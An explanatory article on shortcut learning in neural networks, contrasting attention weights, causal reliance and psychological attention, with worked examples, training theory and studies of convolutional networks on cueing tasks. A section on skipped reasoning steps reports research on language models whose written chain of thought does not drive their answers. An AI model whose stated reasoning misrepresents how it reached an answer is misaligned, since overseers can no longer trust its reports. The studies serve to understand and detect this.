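# Shortcut learning that imitates attention in trained models

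## What attending means and how a shortcut imitates it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to learn a decision rule that works on its training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change, because the rule does not use the content that the task is about. The model is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training adjusts the settings until the program's outputs match the right answers in a collection of examples, but does not specify how the program should reach those answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably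 well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Anyone who saw only the detector's good scores would have assumed that it had examined the lungs. The lungs were the intended content, the part of the input that the task requires the model to use. The metal token was a surface cue, a feature that correlates with the right output in the data but isn't what the task is about. A word, a position, a format or a background can also be a surface cue. Models that answer questions about a picture or a passage, or that carry out instructions, can likewise produce outputs that give the false impression that they attended to the picture, passage or instruction. Whether they did depends on what "attend" means, and the word has at least three largely unrelated meanings.

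### Weights, reliance and selective attention

In machine learning, "attention" usually refers to a calculation. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. In an attention layer it computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions:

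$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. These weights set how much each input position contributes to the layer's output.

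A position's contribution to the sum depends on both its weight and the value vector that the layer multiplies by that weight. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.02 adds 0.018 to the sum, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 1 adds 0.1, more than five times as much. Vaswani and colleagues also ran eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Their encoder alone had six layers, so it produced 48 separate tables of weights for a single input. Each layer also adds its output to its input, so information at a position can travel onward without passing through the weights. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights can explain what a model does.

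Reliance is the causal dependence of the output on a part of the input. Researchers establish it by changing that part and checking whether the output changes. The definition doesn't refer to queries, keys or any other mechanism, so it applies equally to a transformer, a simpler network and a person. It also covers reliance on the intended content, on a surface cue, or on both.

Psychologists use "attention" differently, and define selective attention as the prioritised processing of some of the available information. They infer it from behaviour such as faster or more accurate responses. In the standard cueing task, a person looks at a central point while a cue marks the left or right side, and then a target appears, usually on the marked side. In the first experiment of *Neural correlates of the deployment of spatial attention*, 39 people responded 51 milliseconds faster, and 3% more accurately,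 when the target appeared on the cued side. Participants are supposed to keep their eyes still in such tasks, so researchers attribute the difference to how the brain processes the image. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, identifies the common core of the many definitions as the "flexible control of limited computational resources". On that account, processing one thing better means processing something else less well. The weights in a transformer sum to one, so raising one lowers the total of the others, but the layer still computes a key and a value for every token, and no token gets less processing.

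Psychologists only partly agree on what attention means. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* treats attention as selection and concludes that selection covers only about half of what the word means. This narrower sense is enough for judging models, because it is what people mean when they say that a system attended to a picture and ignored the rest.

Each of the three can occur without the others. Models that take both images and text can give large weights to tokens they don't rely on. In these models, a few image tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight whatever the question is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by the mismatch between its large weight and small contribution. In four of the ten models studied in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within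 the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. When the researchers edited the keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention, accuracy changed by at most three points. In the Gemma-4 models, however, the sinks carried values of ordinary size, and removing them did change the output. A large weight alone therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on a token.

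Reliance without attention weights is even easier to find, because many networks have no attention layer but still depend on their inputs. Even in a transformer, lowering the attention weights on an input does not always remove the dependence on it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers with a penalty on attention to the camera image. One of them still followed an irrelevant visual cue, against its instruction, in an average of 68% of test episodes.

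A person can also selectively attend to something without relying on it to answer. Suppose the cue in the laboratory task marks the left side and the target appears on the right. The person gives priority to the left, but their answer depends only on what appears on the right.

In the remaining case, a system behaves as if it attends selectively but has neither attention weights nor a shortage of resources. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, trained an image network without an attention mechanism to detect targets. The network used the cues and predicted how cues affect people's accuracy. The cueing effect stayed the same size when the researchers made the network smaller, which is evidence against a scarce resource as its cause. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial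 neural network*, discuss a follow-up study in which a box surrounded the target 80% of the time. Training produced units that responded to the combination of box and target. Those units helped only when the target appeared inside the box, and one would expect that alone to produce a cueing effect.

Chapman and Denison doubt that this amounts to selectivity in the human sense. People who are told the colour of the car they are waiting for can immediately look for that colour, without training. They also do better at an attended place even when a later signal tells them with certainty which place to report on, so that the early cue no longer helps them decide. There is no reason to expect that benefit from a network that has learned only which cues go with which targets. Srivastava and colleagues would reply that the classic signatures of attention may never have required a limited resource.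 Either way, a cueing effect in a trained network is good evidence that the network relies on the cue, but poor evidence that it gives anything priority.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by three increasingly strict tests. The first is whether a decision rule gives the right outputs on the training data. The second is whether it also works on new examples from the same source, which is how developers ordinarily test a model. This is called an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". The third is whether the rule works on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut passes the first two tests but fails the third, while the intended solution passes all three.

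One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network learned these positions and did very well on new images that followed the same pattern. When location no longer predicted the answer, its performance fell to the level of guessing. Most people would use shape to distinguish the images, but the network never did. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data indicated which of these rules the network's makers wanted.

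In the same work, Geirhos and colleagues give a human parallel. Alice has spent weeks immersed in the history of Hannibal, while Bob learned the chapter by rote the night before. The exam question is how many elephants Hannibal had (19, 34 or 40), and Bob gets a good mark. On marks alone he looks like the better student. An essay question would expose him because rote learning wouldn't be enough to answer it, but he has no reason to study differently while the exams stay as they are. Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a story, from a personal communication and not a published experiment, about rats that seemed to tell the colours of maze walls apart but were smelling the paint. They advise against crediting a model with a higher ability when a shortcut adequately explains its success.

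Gerigk and colleagues put the idea into symbols. Their subject is robots that receive an instruction and a camera image, but the definition carries over to other models. Let T be the thing the task asks for, Z a cue that is irrelevant to it, U the rest of the relevant input, and A the output. In the training data T and Z are statistically dependent:

$$I_{\text{train}}(T;Z)>0$$

The symbol I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another; it is zero when the two are independent. The intended rule and the shortcut rule are then

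$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A\mid U,T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A\mid U,Z)$$

where π gives the probability of each output in light of whatever stands after the bar. The shortcut rule lets Z stand in for T. It keeps U, however, and this is much of the reason why shortcuts pass for attention. A robot with a shortcut does not flail about. It finds the object, grasps it and carries out a task competently, only it is the task that the background suggests and not the one in the instruction. On the training combinations the two tasks are the same. They differ in a crossed test, where the surface cue and the intended content point to different outputs: the instruction for task A with the cue for task B, and the reverse.

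### An example with numbers

Suppose a model classifies short reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and both kinds are equally common. Favourable reviews tend to end in an exclamation mark and unfavourable ones in a full stop, so the punctuation agrees with the text in 95% of cases. The table gives the scores of four imaginary models on an ordinary test, on reviews where punctuation and text disagree, and on a balanced set where they disagree in half the reviews.

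| Model | Ordinary test | Cue and content disagree | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the punctuation | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Uses the text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the text for 60% of reviews, the punctuation for the rest | 98% | 60% | 80% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the ordinary test, a model that ignores the text and follows the punctuation scores 95%, only five points below a model that uses the text perfectly. Only 50 of 1,000 reviews distinguish the two, because both rules give the right answer on the other 950. Worse, a model that reads every text but misjudges one review in 20, whatever the punctuation, also scores 95%. On the reviews where text and punctuation disagree, that model still scores about 95%, while the model that follows the punctuation scores 0%. A score of 50% on the balanced set could come from either following the punctuation or guessing, but guessing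 would almost never produce a score of 0% on the disagreeing reviews.

By the formal definition, the punctuation carries about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to determine the right answer in the training data, and no information about it in the balanced set.

Trained image models show the same pattern, though less cleanly. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), models trained early on a highly predictive texture scored well on matched tests but often failed when texture and object conflicted. Models did better on these conflicts when the texture was just as visible but less predictive.

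Researchers have no unified formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026). Some call a feature a shortcut if it fails when the data change, others if its link with the answer is not causal, and others if tiny deliberate alterations of the input can break it. Li and colleagues compare pairs of inputs that share one feature and differ in another, and calculate a shortcut bias between 0 and 1. The model that follows the punctuation would get a bias of 1 and the model that uses the text a bias of 0, which is sensible. But they also prove that any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature, provided that a fully correct feature exists. Their notion of a feature includes the model's own answers, so the theorem covers ordinary mistakes that few people would call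 shortcuts.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a definition that is, if anything, too narrow. It counts a cue as spurious only if the cue adds information about the answer that the intended content lacks during training, and adds none afterwards. In the review example, the text already settles the answer completely, so the punctuation adds nothing and would not count as spurious. The formulation of Gerigk and colleagues fits better when the intended content is sufficient by itself but the model neglects it.

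### Attribution, probes and activation patching

Test scores don't show where in the input or in the network an answer came from, so researchers also use methods that examine the model directly. An attribution method, also called a salience or saliency method, scores each part of the input by its supposed importance to the output. Some methods cover the parts one at a time and record how much the output changes. Others calculate how steeply the output would rise or fall with a small change in each input number. Attribution is an attempt to measure reliance, meaning which parts of this particular input the answer depended on. For the model that follows the punctuation, a good method should highlight the exclamation mark and not the words. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that saliency maps can fail basic sanity checks or shift under small perturbations, so a high score doesn't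 prove that the model relied on that part of the input.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. For example, they might collect the activations for several thousand reviews and train a probe to predict whether each review was favourable. A probe can show that information about a property is present in the model in a readable form, but not that the model relies on it, because a model can contain information that it never uses. In Gerigk and colleagues' work with robots, a change in training largely stopped the models from following the visual cue, but probes could still read from the image activations which task the cue went with.

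Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. Suppose two reviews have the same favourable text, but one ends in an exclamation mark and the other in a full stop. The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations, then runs it on the first review again, substituting the second review's activation at one layer and position. If the answer flips from favourable to unfavourable, the influence of the punctuation passed through that spot. If nothing changes, the researcher tries other layers and positions. Patching thus extends the idea of reliance from the input to the inside of the network by finding which internal activations the output depends on. How much it reveals depends on the pair of inputs. If the reviews had also differed in wording, a flip would have shown that the spot matters,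 but not whether it carried the difference in wording or in punctuation.

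## Theory: why training favours surface cues

Activation patching can locate a cue's influence inside a trained network, but it can't explain why training produced that influence. The cue's ability to predict the label is only part of the explanation, because networks often rely on a cue even when the intended content predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the labels in the training set. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. In the earlier review example, the punctuation had a predictivity of 95% and the text 100%, but an exclamation mark is much easier to detect than a favourable opinion.

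### Predictivity and availability

To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data from two hidden numbers: a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c, which plays the part of the intended content. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. The generator draws each hidden number from a bell curve centred on μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones, so the number's sign usually matches the label. Its predictivity ρ depends only on μ:

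$$\rho=\Pr(y=\text{sign}(z))=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\text{erf}\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

A μ of 1.28, for example, gives a predictivity of 90%. The network never sees the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers, x, in which each feature lies along its own random direction w:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

The amplification α sets how large the feature is in the input, and so how available it is, without changing its predictivity. In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a feature less available by first passing it through several layers of a random network.

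Some use of the shortcut is perfectly reasonable, since two imperfect clues can be better than one. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the core feature 90%, and the two have a correlation of 0.6, the best possible rule still gives the shortcut about 40% of the weight it gives the core. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which they obtained by a standard method called linear discriminant analysis. They tested both on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the hidden numbers and gave each a reliance score, which is higher the more closely its decisions follow the shortcut and not the core feature. The shortcut bias is the difference:

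$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias. With a single hidden layer, a linear network (whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs) stayed close to the optimal classifier, but a network with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) had a shortcut bias.

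Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically, using an approximation for very wide networks called the neural tangent kernel. In the linear case, the network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. In the ReLU case, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of α and μ. By that formula, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's amplification is 1.24 times the core feature's. Their claim that the bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures is stronger than the proof supports. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative. The result gives the direction of the bias but little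 information about its size.

The same pattern appeared in images, however. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose again when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

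### The first step of training

Availability affects even logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, from the start of training. Suppose the input has two numbers. The cue x_s is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label y in 90% of examples. The content x_c is +1 or −1 and always has the same sign as the label. The classifier computes a score f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c, and training reduces the average cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is small when the score is large and has the right sign.

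Both weights start at zero. The first step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes each weight by η/2 times the average of the label multiplied by the input:

$$\Delta w_s=\tfrac{\eta}{2}(0.9\times 10-0.1\times 10)=4\eta,\qquad \Delta w_c=\tfrac{\eta}{2}\times 1=0.5\eta$$

After one step, the weight on the cue is 8 times as large as the weight on the content, and the cue itself is 10 times as large as the content. The cue therefore contributes 40η to the score and the content 0.5η, a ratio of 80 to 1. As a result, the classifier follows the cue on every example, including the 10% where the cue is wrong.

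The classifier prefers the cue only early in training. With a step size of 0.01, the content outweighs the cue after about 1,000 steps, and the classifier then gets every example right. If training continues, the cue's contribution settles near 1.1 while the content's grows without limit. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites the general result behind this, that linear networks converge to the maximum-margin classifier when a straight boundary can separate the classes. That classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, and in this case it uses only the content.

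Long training doesn't necessarily stop a linear model from relying on a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a similar linear task with an amplified shortcut and a perfect stable feature. Their model still depended more on the shortcut when the training loss was around one billionth. It used the shortcut for the examples where the shortcut worked and overfitted the rest, fitting them through peculiarities that don't recur in new data. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the maximum-margin tendency itself. A cue of amplitude 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same score as a cue of amplitude 1, so relying on it and memorising the exceptions can require smaller weights overall. Neither the two-number example nor the data of Hermann and colleagues contain anything a model could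 use to memorise the exceptions, which probably explains why Hermann and colleagues' linear networks did so well.

### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability depends on its simplicity as well as its amplitude. Standard training tends to find simple rules, and researchers had mostly used this simplicity bias to explain why neural networks work well on new data. Shah and colleagues showed its disadvantages, measuring a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

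In one study, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each enough on its own to give the right answer. To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, they shuffled its values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When images combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

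In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the banded features always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test data. Networks of the same kind could learn the banded features, and scored 100% when the simple feature was absent. On the training data the networks scored 98% to 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions, much as in the work of Puli and colleagues. This result is more serious than the early preference in logistic regression because these networks had finished training and Shah and colleagues had tried several training settings.

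Their theorem is narrower than their experiments, covering only a network with one hidden layer after a fixed number of training steps. It shows that the weight on the simple feature becomes far larger than the weight on a three-band feature, even when the simple feature separates the classes by a smaller distance. The preference for the simple feature therefore does not depend on its separating the classes more widely. However, the definition of simplicity requires knowing the features in advance, which is easy in synthetic data and hard in photographs or text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note the lack of a general definition and provide a rigorous one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

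### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a model learns but not why it fails to learn another that would also help. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a possible reason, which is that frequent features prevent the learning of rarer ones that are just as informative. In a small network, they found that the time needed to classify a class confidently is inversely proportional to both the size of its inputs and its share of the examples. A class with inputs twice as large and three times as many examples would take about a sixth as long.

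Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, generalised the idea from frequency to any difference in strength. Under cross-entropy loss, an example influences the weights less as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Its influence is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007 at a score of 5 in the right direction. Once a cue alone produces scores that high, the examples that contain it contribute almost nothing to learning other features.

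The logistic regression above shows a partial case. At the first step, every example pushes the weight on the content upwards with a force of 0.5. Once the classifier has learned the cue, the average push is only 0.18, and half of it comes from the one example in ten where the cue is wrong. Those exceptions eventually let the content outweigh the cue. If the cue had been right every time, the content would have ended up contributing a hundredth as much as the cue, however long training lasted.

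Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation in terms of the trained network's response to a feature, z*, and the strength of a feature in the data, s. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

so making one feature stronger weakens the final response to the other. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network.

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores instead of large weights so that the network can't become extremely confident based on one feature. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and a network with the penalty scored 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, but it was less confident in it and had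 also learned the shapes. They conclude that the harm comes from failing to learn the content, not from learning the cue.

The digit experiment doesn't isolate starvation, though, because colour was also the more predictive feature in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time, and even an optimal classifier would have favoured colour. Hermann and colleagues similarly criticise the theory for mixing predictivity with availability in its notion of strength. Their networks also had a shortcut bias when trained with squared-error loss, so starvation under cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation.

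### Skipped reasoning steps

These results concern classifiers, whereas language models learn autoregressively, by predicting each token from the ones before it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small three-layer transformers in this way on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Each training example is a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, such as

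$$a\times b-c\;\rightarrow\;d-c\;\rightarrow\;o$$

A model can calculate the answer from the intermediate step, d, in one operation, or directly from the problem in two. To find out which it does, Wang and colleagues replaced d with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

With clean data the models used the step because it offered the easier calculation, so simplicity bias favoured the intended procedure. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the steps but only 1% of the problems, the models first relied on the step and were right about 90% of the time, then switched to skipping it and reached about 99%. As in the logistic regression, the models used the easier source of information first and the more predictive one later, but here the later rule was the undesirable one.

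Wang and colleagues then added a shortcut feature. In problems of the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, they treated a c of 0, 2 or 19 as a cue that the answer is probably 0. On these problems the models more often reached the right answer after a wrong step, and replacing the step changed their predictions less. Wang and colleagues conclude that models skip reasoning steps more when the shortcut is present.

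The arithmetic could produce much of this difference. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that faithfully uses the step would give the same answer after the replacement. A perfectly faithful model would keep the same answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems and 8% of all problems. A c of 2 is also a poor cue, since it gives an answer of 0 only one time in 19. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of problems within the same model, not models trained with and without the shortcut, so the experiment is at best weak evidence that the shortcut taught the models to skip.

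### From small networks to large pretrained models

Theoretical work on small networks can identify causes because researchers know every feature and can change one at a time. It shows that a network can rely on a weaker cue even when it has the capacity to learn the content, and that the exceptions to a cue matter a great deal. It can't predict which cues a large pretrained model will use, because the features available to such a model at the start of a new task depend on its earlier training. Neural tangent kernel theory, by contrast, assumes that a network's features barely change during training.

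More training data could plausibly help by supplying more exceptions to the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, counting the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct the errors it leaves. In the review example, following the punctuation leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per review. If the rule that uses the text took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the smaller total after about 3,500 reviews. More data can thus rule out a simple shortcut, unless the shortcut is never wrong. Marty and colleagues also find that limited data can help, by preventing a network from learning a complex but unreliable cue. They confirmed these predictions on partly artificial data, not on large language models.

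There is less direct evidence on large models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of the Tülu 3 language model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental correlations from those examples, such as leaving out the usual introductory remark when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend with size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that 15 models that take images and text, including the best available in mid-2025, frequently relied on misleading correlations. Neither result shows that simplicity bias or gradient starvation was the cause. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had measured simplicity bias mainly in simple models. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*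 (2026) offers a theory for large language models, but it assumes what needs explaining, that shortcuts are much easier to learn than causal reasoning.

Larger models seem to rely on their written steps rather than skip them. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked 25 language models to track objects as they were swapped between boxes, and replaced one of each model's written steps with a wrong one. The larger models' answers followed the altered step more often. They probably had no alternative, since without written steps, no model of up to 14 billion parameters did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. The small transformers of Wang and colleagues could skip steps because they could do the whole calculation internally. Whether a model skips its steps therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model, so results from a three-layer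 network don't show whether a larger one will skip them.

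## Laboratory attention tasks given to networks without attention

In the review example, the punctuation predicted the answer and so could replace the text. The cues that psychologists use to study attention predict where the relevant part of an image is likely to be, but not what the answer is. Image networks with no attention mechanism learn to benefit from such cues much as people do, and researchers disagree about whether these networks imitate attention or have a simple form of it.

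### Three tasks for people

The tasks concern covert attention, which means giving priority to part of a scene without moving the eyes towards it. The best known is the cueing task described earlier, called Posner cueing after psychologist Michael Posner. In the version that *The reliability paradox* describes, an arrow in the centre of the screen points to one of two boxes, and 300 to 600 milliseconds later an X appears in one of them. Participants press a key as soon as they see the X. The arrow is valid, meaning that it points to the box where the X appears, on 80% of the 640 trials, and participants know this. According to *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks*, some trials in one of Posner's own experiments had a plus sign instead of an arrow, and participants had to divide their attention between the two sides. Psychologists take better performance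 after valid cues than after invalid ones as a sign of covert attention.

In visual search, people look for a target among distractors, and researchers vary the number of items, called the set size. Extra items make little difference to search time if the target has a unique feature, such as being the only red bar. But if the target is a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, each additional item typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds. Woodman (2026) explains in *Visual attention* that researchers read this extra time as evidence of a limited capacity to process objects. One popular account is that attention moves from item to item and each move takes time.

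Contextual cueing involves learning during the experiment. Chun and Jiang asked people to find a rotated T among Ls and report its orientation. Each of the 30 blocks of trials mixed 12 recurring layouts with 12 new ones. *Effects of repeated testing in a pen-and-paper test of selective attention (FAIR-2)* reports that people responded faster to the recurring layouts from about the sixth block. The target positions recurred in the new layouts too, so people must have learned something about the arrangement of the distractors. The usual interpretation is that a familiar arrangement guides attention to the target. *Contextual cueing of visual search* instead attributes the benefit to a better strategy for moving the eyes, in which case the benefit would not come from covert attention.

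### The same tasks for a network

In a 2024 study, Srivastava and colleagues trained convolutional networks on all three tasks. A convolutional network applies small filters across an image to detect local patterns, then combines the results in dense layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. These networks were feedforward, meaning information passed through them once, with no loops. For the cueing task, they had three convolutional layers and two dense layers, with about 180,000 units in total.

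The training images for that task showed a noisy background with a box on the left or right, and the network had to detect a tilted line. The line was inside the box in 40% of the images, on the opposite side in 10% and absent in the other 50%. Training adjusted the network only to detect the line correctly. Miguel Eckstein, one of the researchers, stresses in UC Santa Barbara's *AI learns to pay covert attention* that the network received the cue and the image at the same time, with no prior information about what the cue meant.

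The trained networks detected the target more accurately when it appeared at the cued location, when there were fewer distractors, and when the layout was familiar. *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a thesis on this work, compared the networks on each task with 18 people and with a Bayesian ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image and the cue given the exact statistics of the task. The ideal observer also produced the human patterns, but the networks matched people's results more closely. The networks' cueing and context effects were similar in size to the ideal observer's and extended to cues that had not appeared in training.

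Extra distractors can harm even a network with no limit on its capacity, because each one is another opportunity for a mistake. If noise makes each distractor look like the target 5% of the time, one distractor causes a false alarm in 5% of images, but eight cause at least one false alarm in 34%. Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention*, found that set size affected two convolutional networks about as much as it affected models with unlimited capacity, and less than it affected models with a capacity limit. To argue from a set-size effect that attention is limited, researchers therefore need to show that the effect is larger than these unavoidable mistakes would produce.

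### How an 80% valid cue raises accuracy

A small calculation shows how a cue can help without improving the processing of any location. Suppose a box marks one of two locations in every image. The target is present half the time, and when it is present, it is inside the box 80% of the time. Let L_c measure the evidence at the cued location, as the number of times more probable that evidence would be if the target were there than if it were not. L_u is the same ratio for the uncued location. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the target is present are

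$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}=0.8\,L_c+0.2\,L_u$$

and the best answer is "present" whenever the odds exceed 1. Without a useful cue, both weights would be 0.5.

Now suppose that each location has a simple detector, which responds 75% of the time when the target is there and 25% of the time when it isn't. A response gives a ratio of 3 and silence gives a ratio of 1/3. There are four possible results:

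| Which detectors respond | Odds with the 80% cue | Best answer | Odds with a useless cue | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued location only | 2.47 | Present | 1.67 | Present |
| Uncued location only | 0.87 | Absent | 1.67 | Present |
| Both | 3.00 | Present | 3.00 | Present |
| Neither | 0.33 | Absent | 0.33 | Absent |

The cue leaves the accuracy of both detectors unchanged and affects the answer only when the uncued detector responds alone. That response is more likely to be a false alarm than a target, so the observer does best to ignore it. The observer then detects 75% of targets at the cued location and 25% at the uncued one, a cueing effect of 50 percentage points. Overall accuracy rises only from 68.75% to 70%, entirely because of fewer false alarms.

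Real evidence comes in degrees, which makes the effect less extreme. If the evidence ratio at the other location is 1/3, a "present" answer needs a ratio of only 1.17 at the cued location but 3.67 at the uncued one. A faint line inside the box would be enough, while a line outside it would have to be clearer.

A network can learn these weights from its mistakes. When only the uncued detector responds, the target is absent 54% of the time, so a network that answers "present" is wrong more often than right, and training reduces the influence of that response. When only the cued detector responds, the target is present 71% of the time, and training increases its influence. The box appears equally often with and without a target, so it helps only if the network combines it with the line.

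The trained network relies on the intended content and uses the cue to weight each piece of evidence. In the shortcuts of Gerigk and colleagues, by contrast, an irrelevant cue replaces the intended content. A network that followed the box and ignored the line would score 50% on the cueing task. The trained network still depends on a regularity in the training images, and would do worse if the cue became less valid.

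### What the units respond to

In a follow-up study, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein examined all 1.8 million units of ten networks trained on the cueing task. They compared each unit's responses to images with and without the target and the box. Units in the early layers responded to one part of the image and to either the line or the box. Units that responded to both were rare in those layers. Chapman and Denison note that they were most common in the first dense layer, where information from the two sides of the image comes together.

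The cue affected target detection in several ways. Some units added up the evidence from both locations, giving more weight to the cued one, as in the formula above. Others were "location-opponent": a target and cue on one side excited them, while the same stimuli on the other side inhibited them. A third group mixed both patterns, for example by adding up the target evidence from both locations but responding in opposite ways to cues on opposite sides. The ideal observer uses only the weighted sum.

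The remaining mechanism depends on how ReLU units treat negative numbers. Suppose a unit's input is −1 when the target is present and −2 when there is only noise. Its output is 0 in both cases, so the difference is lost. If a box at that location adds 3 to the input, the outputs become 2 and 1, and later layers can distinguish the target from noise. Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, found this mechanism in the last convolutional layer, before the dense layers combine the locations. It is closer to the traditional idea of attention than the weighted sum is, because the cue changes how well the network registers the target at one location. Chapman and Denison attribute the networks' improvement largely to better decisions, not to changes in how the networks represent the image, but the ReLU mechanism is at least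 a partial exception.

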